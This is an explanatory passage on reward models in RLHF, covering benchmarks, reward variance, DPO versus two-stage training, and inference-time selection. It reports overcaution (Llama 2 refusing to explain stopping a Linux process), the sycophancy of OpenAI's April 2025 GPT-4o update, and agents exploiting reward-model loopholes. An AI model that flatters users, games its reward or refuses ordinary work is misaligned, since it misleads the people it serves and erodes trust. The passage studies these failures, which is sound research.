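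"The Alignment Ceiling" uses the term "objective mismatch" for a broader problem. Developers train the reward model to predict choices, train the policy to raise the score, and then evaluate the policy with other tests. They tend to assume that success at one stage carries over to the next, but that assumption can fail. Llama 2's chat model, for example, refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

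*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Within months, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly so that its scores would better predict how reward models perform in real use. It has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Leading reward models score roughly 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

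The researchers tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. They then used each of 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. For PPO training, the benchmark helped only to identify weak reward models. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about as good as one trained by direct preference optimisation on the same data.

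Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had started from a different version of Llama than the policy, hardly improved it. Results were also worse when a reward model had been trained on a different kind of prompt than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own starting model and prompts, rather than download the reward model with the highest score.

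*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs them to be far enough apart. In the three-answer example, scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 would rank the answers just as accurately as 0, 1 and 2, but the algorithm would have almost nothing to learn from because every answer it sampled would get nearly the same reward.

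Razin and colleagues measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over answers the policy is likely to write. It is 0.61 for the original scores in the example and 0.000061 for the compressed ones. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix the example. It wouldn't help a reward model that clearly separates good answers from gibberish but scores all the policy's usual answers about the same, because most of its range goes to answers the policy never writes. They prove that when variance is low, the minimum time needed for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times as long.

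To test this, they used an existing reward model as the "ground truth" and trained five others on its judgements. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself rather than from other models. A sixth kept the ground truth's ranking but compressed the differences between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
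|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved more slowly in true quality when trained with the reward model that had a perfect ranking but compressed scores than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect models even produced more improvement than the ground truth did. After one pass, improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation is weak evidence because there were only a few reward models, and the researchers had deliberately given one of them perfect accuracy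 and low variance. An average of accuracy and variance predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With the imperfect models, true quality levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for this to produce the best answers. Which reward model worked best also depended on the policy.

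These results help explain the difference between the two tests of RewardBench 2. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. PPO also depends on the gaps between scores and on accuracy for the answers the policy writes. A benchmark can be misleading about that accuracy. In the table, the model trained only on other models' answers was the most accurate of the three learned models on those answers but the least accurate on the policy's own. The importance of gaps may also be why the generative reward model in *RRC* lost most of its advantage over the scalar one in training.

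### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made the model much more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday, after seeing how the model behaved, OpenAI changed its standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

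OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

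An invented example shows how sensitive a policy can be to such a change. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering one 3 points higher. If user ratings are added with a weight of 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.5. With β = 0.1, the best policy's odds of flattery are about 55 times lower than the reference policy's at the smaller weight and about 148 times higher at the larger one.

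OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them tested for sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, a more agreeable model will score well on both the trial and the signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings were real human reactions, so matching them more closely wouldn't have solved the problem. We can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the sycophancy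 came from the new signal, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

### Failures of the score and failures of the optimiser

Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target policy from the attempt to reach it. In RLHF, the target is π*, the reference policy reweighted by the scores. If the scores are wrong, even an algorithm that reached the target exactly would produce a bad policy. The reward model that gave apologies high scores had this kind of fault, and so, probably, did the mixture of signals behind the GPT-4o update. A better version of PPO wouldn't fix such faults, but better comparisons, clearer instructions to raters or a different mixture of signals might.

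Training can also go wrong when the scores are sound. For example, low reward variance can slow progress even when the reward model ranks answers perfectly. The result can also depend on how training reaches its target. In the three-answer example, suppose a developer trains with β = 1, makes the result the new reference policy, and trains with β = 1 again. The final probabilities are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, the same as from one round with β = 0.5. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two procedures on language models. The reward model's scores were about equal, as the theory predicts, but true reward was significantly higher when the researchers reset the reference policy. The reward model and the theoretical target were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

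The form of the penalty matters as well. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for unpredictable answers, which doesn't depend on the reference policy. The policies drifted away from the reference and over-optimised, even when the researchers restricted the size of each PPO update very tightly. Well-tuned training with a KL penalty stayed stable, because the penalty grows as the policy moves away. This qualifies a result from Gao and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, but cautioned that this might depend on the training settings.

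Over-optimisation usually happens when the reward model overrates certain answers and the optimiser makes those answers common. The overrating does little damage until then, so developers can respond by improving the reward model or by optimising less, which often takes fewer resources.

To find the source of a fault, a developer can approximate the target without training a policy. Aouad and colleagues did this by sampling 8,192 answers to each prompt from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). If people dislike the most heavily weighted answers, the scores are wrong or β is too low. If they like those answers but dislike what the trained policy writes, the optimiser is the more likely cause. The method works only for targets fairly close to the reference policy, since even 8,192 samples will probably miss an answer that the reference policy writes one time in a million.

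## Why the score is learned in a model separate from the policy

RLHF keeps the reward model separate from the policy, so developers can ask whether a fault lies in the score or in the optimiser. But early researchers separated the two because reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than people have time to give.

### Feedback on less than 1% of an agent's behaviour

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Such agents can need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for people to watch and grade. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on these choices with a Bradley-Terry loss, then used it to score everything the agent did. People gave feedback on less than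 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

On eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the task's true reward, though their training was less stable. Depending on the task, human comparisons were from half as efficient to just as efficient as comparisons that a program generated from the true reward. Human comparisons worked better than the program's on a task with an ant-like robot, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

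Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each game. The agents improved substantially on most games. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback produced a better agent than the game's own score did, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

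Each comparison took a person three to five seconds. The researchers estimated that 5,000 of them would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 of computing for one Atari run. They also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour, a task with no ready-made reward function.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended this work to nine games. Their figures show how much training a learned score can support with limited human feedback. Their largest experiments used 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips, about six hours of footage in total, to train an agent that played for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours.

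Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless, repetitive volleys. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that the early clips didn't cover, where the reward model's scores may be wrong. A separate reward model saves people's time, but in these experiments it needed new comparisons as long as the agent kept changing.

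### Four advantages of separation

Leike and colleagues argued in 2018 that learning the reward model separately from the policy disentangles an agent's objective from its behaviour. One advantage they listed is that people don't have to give feedback on every interaction.

Separating the two also lets developers check the reward model independently of the policy. Ibarz and colleagues did this by comparing the learned reward with the true game score. When a program supplied the comparisons, the two matched reasonably well in most games, so poor play in those games couldn't be blamed on a reward model that had failed to fit its data. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on human choices matched the score badly, partly because people marked the agent down for dying, which the score doesn't do, and partly because the game is very sensitive to labelling errors. The researchers could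 have seen from the agent's play alone that something was wrong, but they couldn't have identified the cause.

Leike and colleagues write that if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimising for. A reward function is hard to understand when it is a neural network with billions of weights, though methods such as scoring every possible one-word answer help. Even if people fully understood a reward model, they would know only what training encourages, and the policy might still have learned something else.

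Keeping the reward model separate from the policy also lets developers switch to a more capable agent or a better algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues used a different kind of reinforcement learning than Christiano and colleagues did, and learning the reward from comparisons worked with both kinds.

The remaining advantage is that raters do not have to do *credit assignment*, which means working out which actions led to a good or bad outcome. A rater can prefer the friendly note to the neighbours without knowing which words made it friendly. Reinforcement learning has to identify those words, by trying many notes and comparing their scores.

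This division of labour assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues state this assumption and give yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking the answer "yes" can be as hard as answering the question. If the user also wants an explanation, the assumption usually holds again, because an explanation is easier to judge than to write.

### How a policy can define its own reward

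DPO challenges this case for separation, because it needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the formula for the best policy, π\*, rearranged to give the score:

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Anyone who had the best policy could therefore work backwards to the score. In the earlier example with three answers, the scores were 0, 1 and 2, and the best policy for β = 1 changed the answers' probabilities from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the scores minus log Z(x), or 1.03.

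Z(x) depends only on the prompt. When the expression above replaces each score in the Bradley-Terry formula, the two Z(x) terms therefore cancel, and nobody has to calculate them:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π\*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π\*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)])

This links raters' choices directly to the best policy. Nobody has that policy yet, so the last step is to put a trainable policy π in its place and fit it by maximum likelihood, as developers do with a reward model:

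loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log[π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)])

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] as the score. That quantity is called the *implicit reward*, and a policy used to score answers with it is an *implicit reward model*. An *explicit reward model* has a separate scoring output.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the substitution doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Adding the right constant for each prompt gives any reward function the form of an implicit reward, and these constants don't change the predicted choices or the best policy.

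Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. As with an explicit reward model, the step is larger when the current scores rank the rejected answer above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) explains that the implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens. Suppose β is 0.1, the friendly note has 40 tokens and the long one has 300. If training makes each token of the friendly note 35% more likely and each token of the long one 4% less likely, their implicit rewards become about 1.2 and −1.2. The gap of 2.4 corresponds to a 92% chance that a rater picks the friendly note, which matches the explicit reward model's prediction. Small changes at each token can therefore add up to a large difference in score. Each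 term in the sum also scores its token, with no extra labelling.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that DPO "does not make reward modeling disappear completely". DPO still trains on people's comparisons and still uses the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose. But its scorer and policy are the same network, so developers no longer have a separate scorer to examine before a policy trains on it.

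### DPO's early results

DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training and developers don't need the extra network that PPO uses to estimate future reward.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did 26% of the time.

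In another test, models had to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at any given KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. PPO's weakness in that case must have been in the optimisation, because it already had the true reward. The experiment is good evidence that PPO was hard to use well in 2023, but much weaker evidence about whether a separate reward model is worth having. Testing that requires a comparison that holds the optimiser fixed.

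### When the two routes should give the same result

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compare two-stage training with a reward model to methods such as DPO that train only on a fixed set of human preference judgements. They report that two-stage training consistently does better across academic, industrial and open-source comparisons. This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the judgements it learned from, and it adds no human judgements when it scores new answers.

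Training a policy against a separate reward model and training it directly on the comparisons provably lead to the same policy under certain conditions. Training must find the exact optimum at every stage. The reward model must be able to represent the same set of reward functions that the policy can represent implicitly. If there is a reference policy, the network must also be able to represent the best policy. The result holds regardless of the number of comparisons or the range of answers they cover. If the two methods produce different policies in practice, at least one of the conditions must have failed.

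The researchers then met these conditions as closely as they could. They used the Reddit summarisation task and the Pythia family of language models, and trained the reward model and the policy from the same fine-tuned model on the same comparisons. They used DPO as the optimiser for both routes. In the direct route, they trained the policy on the human comparisons. In the two-stage route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair for DPO.

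The two-stage route led by about 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers used smaller fractions of the comparisons. Training against the reward model could also improve a policy already trained with DPO on the same data, without any new human judgements.

The gap isn't universal, however. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, good reward models produced policies only about as good as DPO's.

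### The argument that scoring is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the training data by adding prompts barely improved the results, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier even when they contain no new information. The reward model still helped when all the comparisons came from a single policy, which counts against the idea that the gap arises because reward models benefit more from varied data.

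They favour the explanation that a good scorer is simpler than a good policy. In a maze, for example, a scorer only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. Computer scientists call this difference a *generation-verification gap*. The explanation resembles the assumption Leike and colleagues made in 2018.

That alone doesn't explain the results, because the reward model and the policy were about the same size. Swamy and colleagues add that large networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. The reward model can find a simple scoring rule that fits the comparisons, and the second stage searches only among policies that do well under it. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but wouldn't be the best under any simple rule. With unlimited comparisons, the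 two-stage method's advantage should disappear.

Some of the evidence supports the researchers' explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size, which suggests that judging these summaries is fairly simple. The researchers also predicted that the two-stage route's advantage would vanish on tasks where scoring is as hard as writing. When the task was to write a two-word summary, the two-stage route improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. When they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one, there was no improvement. Scoring a summary by ROUGE-L requires the human-written text, and a model that had that text could simply copy it.

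These tests changed more than the relative difficulty of scoring and writing. A reward model that can't predict ROUGE-L accurately gives poor feedback, which wouldn't improve a policy whatever that relative difficulty was. Swamy and colleagues rightly claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

### A model that recognises solutions it can't produce

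*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of this argument. Researchers had repeatedly found that implicit reward models rank answers less accurately than explicit ones. Swamy and colleagues found the same, and attributed it to the implicit model having to learn the harder task of writing. If that were right, an implicit reward model should be poor at recognising answers it can't write.

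Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from Pythia-1B on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. On new networks, the implicit model picked the correct route 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. But when the implicit model had to write its own routes, it produced no correct ones, even for the networks in its training data.

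This result is possible because an implicit reward measures how much training has changed a probability, not how large the probability is. Suppose the reference policy writes a correct route once in a billion attempts, and training raises that to three in a billion. With β = 1, the correct route's implicit reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probabilities of the incorrect routes hardly change, their implicit rewards stay near zero. The model then ranks the correct route above all the incorrect ones, even though it almost never writes the correct route itself. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can reach any given margin between right and wrong answers while the probability of a right answer grows by no more than a fixed factor.

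This is a strong argument against the claim that implicit reward models are less accurate because they must learn to write. It doesn't refute the explanation of why two-stage training produces better policies, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who needs a route can't use a policy that ranks routes correctly but can't write one.

### Surface wording

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to implicit reward models' greater dependence on the exact tokens in an answer. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal state, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. If training raises the score of "Yes, I agree", it will probably also raise the score of "That's my view too". An implicit reward model scores the particular tokens, and raising the probability of one phrase can lower the probability of alternative phrases, including ones that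 mean the same thing.

A version of this has been proved for one-token answers, assuming that training changes only the network's final layer. In that setting, an implicit reward model does no better than chance on tokens that weren't in its training data, but an explicit one can succeed if the network's internal states represent meaning well enough.

They then trained all the weights of several small language models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred answers were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected answers were four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model learned these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit models only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer the paraphrases that disagreed.

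Ordinary data produced smaller differences. The next table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained as an explicit and as an implicit reward model on either general chat or mathematics.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same data set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same, with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
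| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same data set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models trained on mathematics did little better than chance on mathematics from another benchmark, where the answers had a different surface form. Explicit models also produced a wider gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair, relative to the overall spread of scores. This gap matters because reinforcement learning makes slow progress when scores are close together.

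Dependence on wording might also explain why the reward model stopped helping in two of Swamy and colleagues' tests. One used two-word summaries, which can be phrased in few ways, and the other used ROUGE-L, which rewards exact wording. A model that relies on surface tokens should lose little in either test, so these results don't distinguish between the two explanations. The Hamiltonian cycle task probably suits implicit models, since nobody can paraphrase a list of points.

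### Where implicit reward models do as well or better

The table includes one case in which implicit reward models clearly did better than explicit ones. After training on chat, they were about 10 points more accurate on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't know why, and they leave to future work the question of whether there are cases in which implicit models consistently do better.

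Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found explicit and implicit reward models evenly matched on new examples from the training data set. The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, which conflicts with the 10-point gap on chat in the table. Lin and colleagues used different base models and chose different training settings for each kind, including two passes through the data for DPO and one for explicit reward models. The size of the gap may therefore depend a good deal on how carefully researchers tune each method.

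Lin and colleagues' explicit reward models were more accurate than the implicit ones in more than 90% of tests on data from other sources. The gap was usually small, averaging 3% and reaching 7% at worst. In one of these tests, models trained on Reddit posts were tested on news summaries, much like the test in which Rafailov and colleagues' DPO policy beat PPO. A DPO-trained model can apparently write better summaries than a PPO-trained one but rank other models' summaries less accurately than an explicit reward model.

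*RMGAP* (2026) tested whether reward models generalise across diverse preferences. An implicit reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 55.4, and four explicit ones of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The models' training data differed, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the implicit design.

Small differences in accuracy can grow when developers use the scores for further training. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO, had it answer new prompts, and chose new preference pairs using either an explicit reward model or the DPO policy's own implicit rewards. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit scores and to 11.1% with the implicit ones. Implicit scoring requires no additional model, so it can still be a sensible choice when computing power is scarce.

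### Reusing a reward model with a new policy

A reward model that captures what people want should also work for training a new policy from scratch. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them. The new agents had a fully trained reward model from the start, which should have made learning easier. But they did not do significantly better than the original agents in any of the nine games, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the new agents found loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose dramatically while the actual game score fell.

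The original agents could have exploited similar loopholes, but new comparisons were collected throughout their training, so the reward model could learn to give such behaviour lower scores as soon as it became common. The successful agents were therefore trained with a series of reward models, and the last one alone wasn't enough to reproduce them.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the problem in simpler settings, where a program generated the comparisons from the true reward. In one experiment they trained a simulated running robot together with a reward model, then froze the reward model and used it to train new robots. They kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how long the first robot practised between rounds of comparisons, so that its total practice ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. With more practice,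 the first robot ran better but the new robots ran worse.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that a robot that practises more supplies clips that mostly show good running. The reward model then learns little about how to get from flailing to running, even though every new robot starts by flailing. So the performance of the policy trained alongside a reward model can be a misleading guide to the reward model's quality.

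Their other experiment rewarded an agent for staying in one of two rooms. The first agent rarely visited the other room, so the comparisons contained little about it, and a single reward model sometimes gave places there very high scores by accident. Some new agents sought out those places and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models solved the problem, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. Averaging made almost no difference to the first agent, so the researchers wouldn't have noticed the benefit without training new agents.

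McKinney and colleagues argue that if a learned reward can't train a new policy, the method that produced it shouldn't count as reward learning. At most, they argue, it is a way to learn a policy from preferences, with the reward model as a helpful intermediate step. By that standard, some methods that use a separate reward network have more in common with DPO than they appear to.

It is unclear how far these results apply to chatbots. A new language-model policy starts from a model that already writes fluent text, so its first outputs won't be random. But the choice of policy still matters, since some of the best reward models in Malik and colleagues' tests hardly improved a policy that had started from a different version of Llama than they had.

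Lambert advises developers to collect comparisons of answers from the family of models they are currently training. Models differ in their writing habits, and a reward model is more reliable on habits that appear in its training data. He adds that the need for such data isn't well documented, although the reports on Llama 2 and early versions of Claude describe several rounds of RLHF.

New comparisons are expensive. Lambert describes a small contract with a data supplier as costing about $500,000 and delivering comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers will probably discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems, and they usually hope the model will improve by the fourth or fifth week. If they can't use the data promptly, it often becomes outdated.

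## Using a reward model without reinforcement learning

A developer can use a reward model without reinforcement learning. The simplest way is to generate several answers and show the user the one that scores highest. The developer can also use the scores to guide the policy while it generates an answer, or to choose which text a model trains on.

### Choosing among finished answers

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change, but the user in effect gets answers from a different policy that gives high-scoring answers more often.

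In the earlier example, three possible answers score 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Best-of-4 returns the top answer unless all four samples miss it. The chance of that is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the user gets the top answer 59% of the time. The user gets the worst answer only if all four samples are the worst one, which happens 6% of the time, and gets the middle answer the other 35%.

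*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that best-of-n returns a given answer with probability Fⁿ − F₋ⁿ, where F is the chance that one sample scores no higher than that answer and F₋ is the chance that it scores lower.

In the example, best-of-4 raises the average score from 0.70 to 1.53, at a KL divergence of 0.56 from the reference policy. The KL-regularised optimum would average 1.55 at the same divergence, so best-of-4 comes close to the best possible average. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n matches or beats reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence.

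### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Researchers often give the KL divergence of best-of-n as

log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive this by placing every possible answer on a scale from 0 to 1 by rank, so that a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. The highest of n samples falls at position u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n.

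The derivation assumes that the policy never gives the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that, in general, the formula is only an upper bound. For best-of-4 in the example, it gives 0.64, while the true value is 0.56. For best-of-1,000, it gives 5.9, but the true value can't exceed log(1/0.2), or 1.61, because selection can at most return the top answer every time.

They also prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. Any particular wording of a page-long letter is so unlikely that the formula is almost exact. For a yes-or-no question, the formula can be far off, and plotting quality against it will make best-of-n look worse than it is.

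The bound grows with the logarithm of n, so strong optimisation soon requires a very large number of samples. Sixteen samples per prompt allow a divergence of up to 1.8, while a divergence of 10 takes about 60,000. Most of the benefit also comes from the first few samples. The selected answer outscores a fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the fresh sample is as likely as any other to be the best of the n + 1. The limit is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. These are wins according to the reward model, and people may judge the answers differently.

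### Steering an answer as the policy writes it

A reward model can also influence the choice of each token. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the usual rule:

token's score = log π_ref(token | prompt, text so far) + w × r(prompt, text so far + token)

The system then picks each token with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The weight w sets how much the reward counts, and with w = 0 the policy generates text as usual.

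Suppose the note to the neighbours begins "Hi, I'm writing to", and the policy would continue with "ask" 60% of the time and "complain" 40%. If the reward model scores the two versions 0.5 and −0.5 and w is 1, the odds of "ask" rise from 1.5:1 to about 4.1:1, so the system picks it about 80% of the time.

The rule resembles the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, with w in place of 1/β, but it yields a different policy because the optimum weights whole answers. Matching the optimum token by token would require averaging exp(r/β) over every way the policy might finish the answer, which is too much to compute. The token-level rule uses the score of the unfinished text instead.

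That score can be badly wrong if the reward model learned only from finished answers. "Hi, great playlist last night" is useless as a complete note because it asks for nothing. A reward model may therefore score it below "Turn it down after eleven", even though the first opening could lead to a much better note. For a search that commits to one partial answer and finishes it once, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines the right score as the expected value of the finished answer over the ways the policy might continue.

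*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example from a reward model designed to give coherent scores throughout an answer. When the prompt asks for the capital of Italy and the answer is "It is Rome", the score drops over the first two words, which carry no information, and rises sharply at "Rome". Adding "GA", which changes the answer to a city in the US state of Georgia, lowers the score again.

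Chittepu and colleagues compared three ways of scoring unfinished text. ARGS applies an ordinary reward model to it. PARGS trains a reward model on partial answers, giving each the label of the full answer it came from, even though a rejected answer can begin well. CD-Q, which trains a network to predict the future reward, did best of the three. But in the main evaluation, which used a separate reward model, all the token-level methods made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model both less helpful and less harmful than it was with no steering.

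ARGS has done better in other tests. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) used it to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, rose from 44.1% to 51.4%, but best-of-64 reached 52.5% in slightly less time. With a smaller model and a weaker reward model, ARGS reduced accuracy from 39.5% to 37.3%.

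### Choosing block by block

A developer can also use the reward model to choose blocks of text, which are longer than a token but shorter than a whole answer. The policy writes several versions of the next block, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from there. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first blocks matter most, since an answer that starts badly is hard to fix later. Its method might try six versions of the first block, then three, two and one of the next three, instead of three versions of each.

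They tested eight language models on harmlessness, positive film reviews and school mathematics. With the same amount of computation, their method beat unassisted answers more often than best-of-30 did in 31 of 32 comparisons. With Mistral-7B on mathematics, it beat them 77% of the time, compared with 54% for best-of-30. Using more computation on early blocks worked better than dividing it evenly, which worked better than using more on late blocks.

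For the harmlessness tests, Quamar and colleagues scored the partial answers with a general-purpose reward model trained on human preferences. Such a model can apparently score blocks of text usefully, even when it can't do so for single tokens.

### Rewriting the end of an answer

Energy-Based Decoding revises finished answers instead of scoring partial ones. In *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample four answers and keep the best. They then cut that answer at a random point, have the policy write a new ending and score the result.

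A new version always replaces the old one if it scores higher. If it scores lower, it replaces the old one with probability exp(−3.5 × d), where d is the drop in score, measured in standard deviations of the four starting scores. A version that scores half a standard deviation lower therefore replaces the old one 17% of the time. The procedure makes 12 attempts to replace the old version.

This is a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, a standard statistical method for drawing from a distribution that can't be sampled directly. The new endings come from the policy itself, so the policy's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, leaving only the scores. With unlimited attempts, the answers would follow the KL-regularised optimum for the standardised scores with β = 1/3.5, which twelve attempts approximate.

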